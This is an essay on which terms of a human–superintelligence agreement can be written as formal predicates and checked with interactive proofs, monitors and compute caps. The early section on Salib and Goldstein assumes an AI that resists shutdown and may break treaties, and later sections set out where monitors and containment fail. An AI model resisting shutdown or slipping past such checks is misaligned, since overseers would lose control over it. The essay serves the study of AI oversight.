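# Which terms of a human–superintelligence agreement can be stated as formal predicates

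## Agreements, predicates and interactive proofs

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers have suggested that people might one day make agreements with such a system, much as states sign treaties. Because the system would be far better than people at planning, calculating and arguing, they would need some way to check whether it was keeping the agreement. Since 1985, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, which let a weak computer test the claims of a much stronger one. These offer only a partial solution, because they work only on claims with an exact meaning and treaties are written mostly in ordinary language. Their usefulness therefore depends on how much of an agreement can be restated exactly, which varies from term to term.

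### Why make an agreement with an AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a detailed case for human–AI contracts. It starts from the premise that people will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and that the AI will have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustrative figures, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

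Salib and Goldstein reject a contract not to fight, because after a breach no court would be left to enforce it. They propose small trades instead. People might give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine, and an ordinary court could enforce that bargain if the law allowed AIs to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. In their model, each completed trade has a payoff of only 3 for each side, but trades repeat and a war happens once. Without discounting for delay, 1,667 trades are worth more than a surprise attack. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, adds that property also matters for deterrence, because an AI that owns nothing and expects people to switch it off has nothing to lose from punishment.

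Even with trade, the game still has two stable outcomes, lasting cooperation and mutual attack, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein compare this to nuclear agreements, which depend on repeated exchanges of information and on verification. They concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI could win a war without losses and would gain nothing from trade, so it would have no reason to keep any bargain. They think such an AI is a long way off, because even an AI better than people at everything would still have low-value work worth handing to them. For a superintelligence, this is the weakest step in their argument, because it requires that the AI's own time or computing power stay scarce and that people not consume something the AI wants more than their labour, such as energy.

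*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes a treaty in which states would commit to peace, with progress measured by war deaths, and each would accept at least one of five protocols. The first protocol rules out nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war with the help of a superintelligence. Draper hopes that a later superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants, and would hesitate to wage war even under orders. He also suggests that researchers look into letting a recently built, or "young", superintelligence sign the treaty as a mark of goodwill. But a system that meant to break the treaty could also sign it, and Draper offers no way to distinguish it from one that meant to comply.

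States are the only parties to the agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose first article bans the development and deployment of superintelligence. Its verifiers would be checking on other people. Under an agreement with a superintelligence, people would be checking on a party that could foresee most of their checks. They could not repeat its calculations in a reasonable time, and they could not safely judge its explanations by how convincing they sound, because a sufficiently able arguer can make a false account as convincing as a true one. A second AI could judge the explanations, but people would then need a reason to trust it.

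### Predicates, provers and verifiers

Interactive proofs avoid this difficulty for a limited range of claims. The verifier can test such a claim without understanding how the other party reached it.

Such a claim has to start as a predicate, an exact condition that is either true or false of any given input. "This number is even" is a predicate of whole numbers. "The entries in this log add up to no more than 500" is a predicate of logs, once the format of a log is defined. In symbols, a predicate is a function *P* that assigns true or false to every input *x* in a set *X*. Formalization means rewriting a sentence of ordinary language as a predicate. The record is the data that the claim is about, such as a log of computing use.

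The strong party, called the prover, claims that *P*(*x*) is true. The weak party, the verifier, asks a series of questions, choosing at least some of them by tossing coins, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The exchange counts as an interactive proof if it has two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, a prover that follows the procedure can get the verifier to accept it, always or almost always.
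- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with a small probability, whatever strategy it uses.

In the usual textbook definition, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false. The exact fractions hardly matter, because the verifier can run the exchange many times and take the majority verdict, which makes the chance of error shrink exponentially with the number of runs. Soundness rests on the verifier's coin tosses and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so nobody has to estimate the prover's ability.

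A colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She can test this claim with an interactive proof. She shows the friend one ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and will be right half the time. If she repeats the test twenty times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore excellent evidence that the colours differ, even though she still cannot see the difference.

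The exchange shows her only that the friend can tell the balls apart, perhaps by a scratch on one of them. That is slightly weaker than the original claim about red and green. This kind of gap between a sentence and the predicate that replaces it is the main drawback of formalization, and it can be far larger with treaty terms. The test also depends on hiding the coin, because a friend who could detect the swap from a movement of her shoulders would pass with two identical balls.

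Completeness matters to a treaty as much as soundness does. If a system that had kept its promise could not prove it, every check would raise a false alarm, and neither side would have much reason to continue the agreement. Because completeness means that a capable prover can nearly always get a true claim accepted, the parties can fairly agree in advance to treat a refusal to take part as a breach.

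### Open texture

Few ordinary words behave like formal predicates. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann identified one reason, which he called "open texture". *Verifiability* (Waismann, 1968), first published in 1945, argues against the view that a statement means whatever would conclusively verify it. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and you go in, see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Neither the way people have used the word "cat" so far nor a closer examination of the animal would settle whether it was one.

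In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a term as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the term applies. Such a term can have any number of clear cases, but its meaning doesn't settle how it applies to cases that nobody foresaw.

Vagueness and ambiguity differ from open texture in that a drafter can fix them in advance. "Tall" is vague because there is no sharp border between tall men and the rest, but anyone who needs a border can set one, such as the 1.835 metres that Shapiro and Roberts suggest. An ambiguous word has two or more meanings, as "month" can mean a calendar month or any period of thirty days, and a drafter can say which one applies. Waismann wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Nobody knows beforehand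 where an open-textured term will leave a gap, so a drafter cannot close it in advance.

Shapiro and Roberts illustrate how a gap in meaning opens with the word "mother", an example from a dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and (adoption and stepmothers aside) the woman who raised it were the same person. When reproductive medicine separated these roles, the old meaning of the word no longer determined which woman was the mother. Speakers who notice such a gap can decide the case by convention, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often comes to light this way, when something everybody took for granted stops being true. A treaty partner that invents new technology at great speed would make that happen often, whether it meant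 to or not.

Philosophers dispute how many words have open texture. Waismann thought that even "gold" did, since a metal might one day pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts describe the received view as exempting words for natural kinds, because "gold" refers to whatever has the underlying nature of gold, and science will eventually settle the doubtful cases. They take no side, but they point out that classification depends on its purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the exemption holds, it would be of little use to a treaty, because it might cover "uranium" but would hardly cover "harm" or "interference".

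A more recent paper, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters for a treaty. Better records may settle whether a term applies when people merely lack the facts, but somebody has to decide when the term's meaning leaves the question open, because more data will not help.

Legal rules have the same problem. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate at all, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core. Logic cannot decide the debatable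 cases, because a judge can deduce that the rule excludes an object only after classifying it as a vehicle, and that classification is what is in doubt. Hart wrote that someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and that a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Hart later used Waismann's phrase "open texture" as a heading in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he saw open texture as an advantage, not just a fault, because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to situations nobody imagined when it was written. Formalizing a rule removes that advantage, because a predicate fixes the result for every case in advance, including cases nobody considered.

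Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this point, doubted even the settled core. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, a working military truck used as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, a predicate that perfectly captures the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" may still get the clear cases wrong, because it leaves out the rule's purpose.

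### A sample agreement and three tests

This section uses a short treaty, invented purely for illustration, to compare different kinds of promise. *C* and *K* stand for numbers that the parties would set.

1. The system uses at most *C* units of computing a month.
2. No system exceeds capability level *K*.
3. The system builds nothing on a prohibited list, and nothing that does the same job as a listed item.
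4. The system does not interfere with human-run infrastructure.
5. The system does no harm to people.
6. The system respects human autonomy.
7. Where the meaning of a term is in doubt, a human panel decides.

Articles 4 to 6 are close to the grand bargain that Salib and Goldstein consider unenforceable, while Article 1 resembles a clause in a commercial contract for computing time. Article 7 of the sample agreement addresses what Hart calls the penumbra, the borderline cases that a rule's wording does not settle. It names the people responsible for those cases, and their answers to set questions can then serve as inputs to a formal statement.

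A proof system can handle a term only if the term passes three tests. The first is that every input must get a definite verdict. "No vehicles in the park" fails because it leaves unclear whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. It passes if the park authority replaces "vehicle" with "anything with a motor that weighs more than 50 kilograms", but the rule then also bans a truck displayed as a war memorial.

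The second test is whether anyone can write the inputs down. "Nobody in the valley was afraid last night" may well be definitely true or false, but no record contains what everyone in the valley felt. A verifier could check their answers to a questionnaire, but the claim would then be about the answers.

A term can pass the first two tests and still fail the third, which is that a proof system must be able to handle the claim. Take the claim that a certain program will never send a message to the power grid, on any input, however long it runs. The program's text is easy to write down, and the claim is either true or false, but no general method settles claims of this form for every program. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check, describes in detail which kinds of claims proof systems can handle.

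A formalization can pass all three tests and still be a poor one. "The system does no harm to people" would pass if the drafters rewrote it as "the hospital register lists no death with the system as its cause", since checking that takes only a simple search through a finite list. But the rewritten term would permit blindness, poverty and any death recorded under another cause. Each article therefore needs to be checked both for whether some predicate can stand in for it and for what that predicate leaves out.

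We assume throughout that the record is true and that the verifier's own machinery works. A proof about a record does not guarantee anything about later conduct.

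## Kinds of statement a weak verifier can check

How hard a claim is to check depends on what evidence would reveal a breach. A single log is enough to reveal some breaches. Others would show only over an unlimited time, or only by comparing several possible histories of the same system. Computer scientists classify formal statements by these differences, and their classes fit treaty terms well.

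| Kind of statement | A treaty sentence of this kind | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one record | "The system used at most *C* units of computing in March." | The log for March |
| Safety property | "The system never opens the dam." | One run, up to the moment the dam opens |
| Liveness property | "The system eventually answers every question from the inspectors." | No finite stretch of any run |
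| Hyperproperty | "Averaged over all its possible runs, the system answers within a second." | Nothing less than the whole set of possible runs |

A verifier who can read the whole log for March can add up the entries. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong et al., 2026) describes a weaker check, called an interactive proof of proximity, for data too long to read in full. The verifier questions the prover and reads only a small random sample of the entries. This reliably exposes a log that differs in many places from every log that meets the condition, but it can miss a log with one bad entry. That is a real weakness for a cap on computing, because one large entry can exceed the cap.

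### Safety and liveness

A run is a complete history of a system, written as an infinite sequence of states. (If the system stops, its last state repeats for ever.) A property is a predicate of runs, and a program has the property if it is true of every run the program can produce. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that are now standard:

- **Safety.** *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy *P*.
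- **Liveness.** *P* is a liveness property if every finite stretch, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that satisfies *P*.

If a system agrees never to open a dam, opening it once breaks the agreement permanently. But a system that agrees to answer an inspector's question eventually has not yet broken its promise even after ignoring the question for ten years, because it could still answer.

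Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Take the promise "The system will keep the dam shut until it has warned the valley, and it will give the warning eventually." A finite record can refute the safety part, "the system never opens the dam before the warning", but not the liveness part, "the system eventually gives the warning". A drafter can therefore always separate out the part of a promise that somebody could catch the system breaking.

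They also proved that any property is the combination of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states. Suppose one article reads "The system never opens the dam, or it ends up permanently in standby", and another reads "The system never opens the dam, or it ends up permanently in active service." The system can't end up permanently in both modes, so together the articles forbid opening the dam. But after opening it, the system could still comply with either article alone, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would never find a breach.

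### Watching one run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system's steps and halting it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot see future steps, so it cannot allow forbidden behaviour on the chance that later steps will correct it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any rule meeting these conditions is a safety property.

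A monitor can enforce "The system never opens the dam" if it can halt the system in time. It can't enforce "The system eventually answers every question", because halting the system would not be justified at any point. It also can't enforce a limit on the average response time over all possible runs, because slow answers in the run it observes may be balanced by quick answers in runs it doesn't observe.

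In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. Likewise, once the AI had the computing time, a monitor could keep it from doing any other work but could not make it deliver the vaccine.

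Drafters can turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as "The system answers every question within thirty days." An answer on the thirty-first day is then a breach, however good the reason for the delay. A monitor can detect this breach but not prevent it, because halting the system does not stop the clock. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in the system's own steps instead of seconds. But a halted system takes no steps, so it could leave an inspector waiting forever without breaking the limit.

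Some monitors that can also insert actions or hold them back can enforce certain rules that are not safety properties. Every monitor needs a complete account of the system's steps and must be protected from tampering by the system. These are ordinary engineering requirements for a firewall, but they would be much harder to meet against a superintelligence.

### Comparing several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a predicate of sets of runs. Whereas a property classifies each run as allowed or forbidden, a hyperproperty applies to a whole system, represented by the set of all runs it could produce. Examples include requirements on averages over runs and non-interference, which compares what people observe with and without another party's actions.

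A few runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. Suppose a system stores a launch code in three parts, and the agreement forbids its possible runs from together revealing all three. A run that reveals one part is harmless by itself, but three runs that each reveal a different part together breach the agreement. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k*-safety if at most *k* runs are needed to expose any breach of it. They proved that such a rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a larger system, made of *k* copies of the original running side by side. To use this result, the verifier needs a description of the system from which to build the copies, not just one observation of the real system.

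A limit on average response time is harder to check, because however many slow runs an inspector collects, the system might have enough fast runs elsewhere to bring the average down. The drafters could instead write "Every answer arrives within a second", which is a safety property, but this would forbid the occasional slow answer that a limit on the average allows.

A system can also stop satisfying a hyperproperty when it becomes more limited. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it breaks the rule, even though every remaining run was already possible before. Removing runs can never break a safety property, however. Under a treaty,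 a system that had only given up some of its abilities might therefore need a new proof for some of its promises but not for others.

### Checking every run at once

A proof about a system's program can cover every run before any takes place. Schneider's limit on monitors does not apply to such proofs. He mentions one use of them, proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a rule and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Written proofs can be enormous, though. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) notes that some proofs about complex logical formulas take up petabytes.

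Interactive proofs can replace such a document with a short exchange. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, for example as its square or cube. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can establish a "yes" in an interactive proof with a verifier whose running time grows polynomially. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the two classes are identical.

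A system with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could examine them one by one. But the claim "No run of this system ever opens the dam" is in PSPACE, because an algorithm given enough time can settle it while storing only a few hundred states at a time. By Shamir's theorem, a verifier with little computing power can check the claim, with only a tiny chance of accepting it if it is false.

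The theorem also covers promises that no monitor could enforce, such as a promise to answer a question eventually. If a system with limited memory can run forever without answering, it must return to an earlier state and can then repeat that loop forever. Proving that no such loop exists therefore proves that the system eventually answers. For a hyperproperty that *k* runs can refute, the verifier can treat *k* copies of the system as one system with *k* times the memory. A verifier that can question two provers who cannot communicate can check still more, including claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, because it can test each prover's answers against the other's.

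Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the prover's work, which is a practical problem even for a superintelligence. According to Chen and colleagues, the prover in the original method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the memory used by the computation being verified. Researchers have since developed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover's work is at most polynomial in the number of steps in the computation. Chen and colleagues extended these to every computation that uses polynomial memory and takes up to about *n*^(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the input. For a 1,000-bit input, that is roughly 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constant factors. The prover still has to carry out the computation, so it needs an algorithm that avoids visiting all 2³⁰⁰ states.

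Such algorithms exist for many real systems, because a compact diagram can often represent a huge set of states. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) builds an interactive proof on this technique. Its program determines whether a system has a stated property and then proves the answer to a separate verifier. In tests that limited the prover to 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and had at most about a one in four million chance of accepting a wrong result. The program was on average almost six times slower than a standard tool that offers no proof. The verifier's work also depends on the number of operations in the prover's calculation, which can grow exponentially in the worst case.

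The program accepts statements about what remains possible, as well as about what happens. One statement about what remains possible is "From every state the system can reach, some course of events still leads to its being switched off." This is a hyperproperty. It is valuable for a treaty, but it doesn't guarantee that people could bring about that course of events.

Some methods need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies doubly efficient proofs to AI safety, distinguishes interactive proofs from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers limited to polynomial computing time. That limitation is a strong reason to prefer proofs in an agreement with a party whose abilities nobody can measure.

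### Undecidability and the containment argument

These results concern systems with a fixed amount of memory. The theory of computation usually deals with an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and there is no general method for answering some questions about such a computer.

The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method answers it correctly for every program. If there were one, somebody could write a program that used the method to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

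Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

To prove this, suppose there were a method for deciding whether any given program will ever open the dam. To find out whether a program *Q* halts, we could apply the method to a new program that runs *Q*, sealed off from the outside world, and then opens the dam. The new program opens the dam if and only if *Q* halts, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

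*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) states the theorem in terms of the function a program computes, so it applies only to behaviour. Properties of the program's text, such as whether it is under a million lines long or contains a particular instruction, are easy to decide.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It defines containment as a procedure that blocks a program from acting if the program would harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a procedure must correctly decide whether any program, given the state of the world as input, will do harm. The paper then constructs a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and afterwards harms people. A perfect test for harm would reveal whether the arbitrary program halts, and no procedure can do that for every program,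 so no perfect test exists. To extend this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts that paper's mathematics but not its conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers need to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved do not require one that does. Jilk proved a similar impossibility result in 2016 and noted that it leaves room for a proof about an individual agent. Fox (2024) goes further in *On Formally Undecidable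 Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable.

CSER's main point is right, and an agreement can use it by putting the burden of proof on the stronger party, so that the system may run only programs for which it supplies a proof of safety. Nobody would then have to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous, because the verifier would reject it for lacking a valid proof.

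Such a rule also excludes some harmless programs, because no sound proof system can prove all of them harmless. If one could, somebody could test any program by running it and watching for harm while searching through all possible proofs of its harmlessness. Either harm or a proof would eventually appear, so this would be a general method for deciding whether programs are harmless, which Rice's theorem rules out.

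Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in an unrestricted programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. Their point about input is stronger than their point about languages, which is weak because programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs in unrestricted languages. Jilk observes that a proof about a learning system must allow for everything the system might experience, and that its makers need a new proof each time they change the code.

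He suggests putting a small, separate program between the agent and the world to check each proposed action and pass on only those the rules allow. People could verify this "deontological governor" once and keep it while the agent changed. But it observes a single run as it happens, so Schneider's limit on monitors applies to it too.

Every physical computer has limited memory, so its behaviour is decidable in the strict sense. For a large machine, though, a general method might need longer than the age of the universe to produce an answer. The practical obstacle is the difficulty of finding a proof, which has changed a great deal since Jilk wrote.

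### Finding proofs and writing statements

In 2016 Jilk expected the burden of proving each new version of an agent safe to stay very high unless there was a breakthrough in software theorem proving. In November 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* reported rapid progress. When people supplied both a program and an exact statement of what it should do, AI systems proved that the program met the statement in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When people supplied only the statement, and the AI had to write both the program and the proof, the success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark expected all three figures to improve soon.

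People can rely on a long proof without understanding it. Tegmark notes that a program of about 300 lines can check a proof of any length, whoever wrote it. If a system stronger than today's best claimed that a program had some exactly stated property, finding the proof would rarely be the obstacle to verifying the claim.

Writing the right statement is now the harder part. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the parties meant. The risk of a mismatch is small for a mathematical claim such as Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line: for any whole number *n* greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A mathematician can compare the formal version with the familiar one in a few minutes.

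Even a modest rule about a computer system is much harder to state. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The formal version needs a predicate that is true of every step that sends a message, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways of sending one, some of them deep inside it. If the drafters miss one, the system can leak the file that way despite a valid proof that it obeyed the formal rule. He recommends testing a formalization by deriving its consequences, trying it on particular scenarios or building a prototype. These methods find mistakes only in the cases someone thinks to try.

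The task is harder still when a term concerns effects in the world rather than the system's own actions. "The system sends no command to the dam" requires a complete list of the channels by which a command could travel. "The system causes no flood" also requires a model of rivers, weather and the people who operate the dam, and any proof would be only as reliable as that model.

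## Caps on computing power and on capability

Caps are the treaty terms closest to predicates because they already compare two numbers. Article 1 of the sample agreement allows the system *C* units of computing a month, and a complete interactive proof for this cap fits on a page. Defining the unit takes more work than the proof. Article 2 caps capability, which has no agreed unit, although OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in November 2026.

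### Proving a total

Suppose the cap is 20 and the system's log for a month has four weekly entries, 3, 5, 2 and 7. Article 1 then becomes the predicate "the entries add up to no more than 20", which is true because they add up to 17.

A log with a line for every job on every chip could run to billions of entries, and a verifier might need help adding them up. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, leaves the addition to the prover. Shamir's theorem builds on this protocol.

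The two sides first give each entry an address made of two binary digits, *x* and *y*. The entry 3 gets the address (0, 0), 5 gets (0, 1), 2 gets (1, 0) and 7 gets (1, 1). The simplest polynomial that takes the right value at each address is:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*

For instance, substituting (1, 1) gives 3 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. The polynomial also has values at addresses that belong to no entry, such as (10, 4), and the check depends on these values. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and 121 is the same as 20.

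The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the four entries add up to 17.
2. The prover adds up the entries over *y* only, leaving *x* open. This gives *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = (3 − *x*) + (5 + 2*x*) = 8 + *x*, and the prover sends 8 + *x*. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 8 + 9 = 17, and sees that this matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. Since 8 + 10 = 18, the prover must now show that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 18.
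4. The prover sends *f*(10, *y*) = −7 + 32*y*. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for *y* and gets −7 + 25 = 18, as required.
5. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 4. The prover's last formula gives −7 + 128 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The verifier works out *f*(10, 4) from the log, also gets 20, and accepts the total.

The verifier then compares 17 with 20 and finds that the system kept to Article 1.

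Suppose the cap had been 16 and the prover falsely claimed a total of 16. It could not send 8 + *x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, but it might send the constant 8, since 8 + 8 = 16. The false line and the true one agree only at *x* = 0. When the verifier picks 10, the prover must defend the claim that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 8, although the real sum is 18. It needs a second false line, such as −7 + 22*y*, which agrees with the true line only at *y* = 0. At *y* = 4 the false line gives 81 but the log gives 20, so the verifier rejects the claim.

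Every other lie has the same problem, because two different straight lines share at most one of the 101 points. A false claim therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of surviving each round. Over two rounds, a false sum has at most a 2/101 chance of passing, or about 2%, however clever the prover is.

That chance of error is too high for a treaty, but a larger modulus reduces it. A log of about a million entries needs twenty-bit addresses and therefore twenty rounds. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, the chance of accepting a false total is less than one in a hundred quadrillion, and the prover sends only forty numbers besides the total.

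Unlike sampling, the protocol also catches a single bad entry. If the last entry were 12 instead of 7, the polynomial would gain an extra term, 5*xy*, and its value would change at every address except those where *x* or *y* is 0.

Arithmetic modulo 101 wraps around, so an entry of 108 is the same as 7. A log of 3, 5, 2 and 108 would pass with a total of 17 although the system had used 118 units. The verifier must therefore check that every entry lies in a permitted range. If the agreed format allows only four binary digits per entry, no entry can exceed 15 and four of them can't exceed 60, so the total never reaches 101. The prover can use the same protocol, with some extra steps, to show that every digit is a 0 or a 1.

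The other is the last step, in which the verifier needs *f*(10, 4). This value depends on every entry, so computing it from the log takes as much work as adding up the log. One way to avoid this is for the verifier to choose 10 and 4 secretly beforehand and update the value as each entry comes in. For a plain total this is no better than a running sum, but the stored value lets the verifier later check the answer to a more complicated question, such as the total for one group of chips, without having kept the log. If the entries are themselves the result of a calculation, further rounds of the protocol can trace *f*(10, 4) back to the raw data.

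The prover can also publish a short cryptographic commitment to the whole log and later prove what value the log implies at (10, 4). Such commitments usually hold only against a prover with limited computing power, so the proof becomes an interactive argument. Reading the whole log once is safer against a superintelligence.

### What counts as a unit of computing

The comparison of 17 with 20 is exact, but it means nothing until the parties define the unit. MIRI's draft treaty shows how much detail that definition takes. Its *Article II* counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. A chip can do more of these operations per second if the numbers are shorter. The article therefore counts the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher,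 so switching formats cannot bring the count below the number of operations the chip performed. If equivalence is proportional to the length of the numbers, as it is in the draft's formula for chip performance, a thousand 32-bit operations count as two thousand, and a thousand 8-bit operations still count as a thousand.

The draft measures hardware against the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any set of chips with more than 16 times that capacity is a "covered chip cluster". Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they aren't covered, but adding a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster.

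The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Only the condition about links contains a number. The last condition can cover an owner who spreads the chips over several towns and keeps the links at 24 gigabits per second, but somebody has to judge what counts as working together. The definition of an AI chip is even looser. It can include hardware designed for something else that people can "effectively" repurpose, and according to a note in brackets, an annex would have to make the definition more precise.

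The limits on training are simpler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These thresholds fit the hardware limit well because sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower one and two years to reach the upper one. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not quickly complete a prohibited run.

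The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors can therefore prove that a number exceeded a limit instead of having to prove intent, which they could not do from a log.

However, an exact limit on computing power can become less effective at limiting capability over time. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data keep raising what developers can get from a given amount of computing, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty took effect would be more capable than one trained with that amount today. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that were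 the most capable of their time. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, also sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, although it counts later fine-tuning as well. MIRI's plan addresses the problem by letting the parties change the thresholds and by restricting research into better algorithms. The research restriction needs its own definition of "research", because a FLOP count can't provide one.

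The unit in Article 1 of the sample agreement, the operation, may not apply to every computing device. A superintelligence might design an analogue device that settles into the answer to a problem the way a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, with no separate steps to count. "Operation" is open-textured in Waismann's sense, so the parties would have to decide how to count operations for such a device before they could prove anything about it.

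### Capping the share spent on "capabilities"

A cap on all computing limits useful work along with dangerous work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a narrower cap for AI companies, on only the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. A company could keep all its chips but would have to move many of them to serving customers and to safety research.

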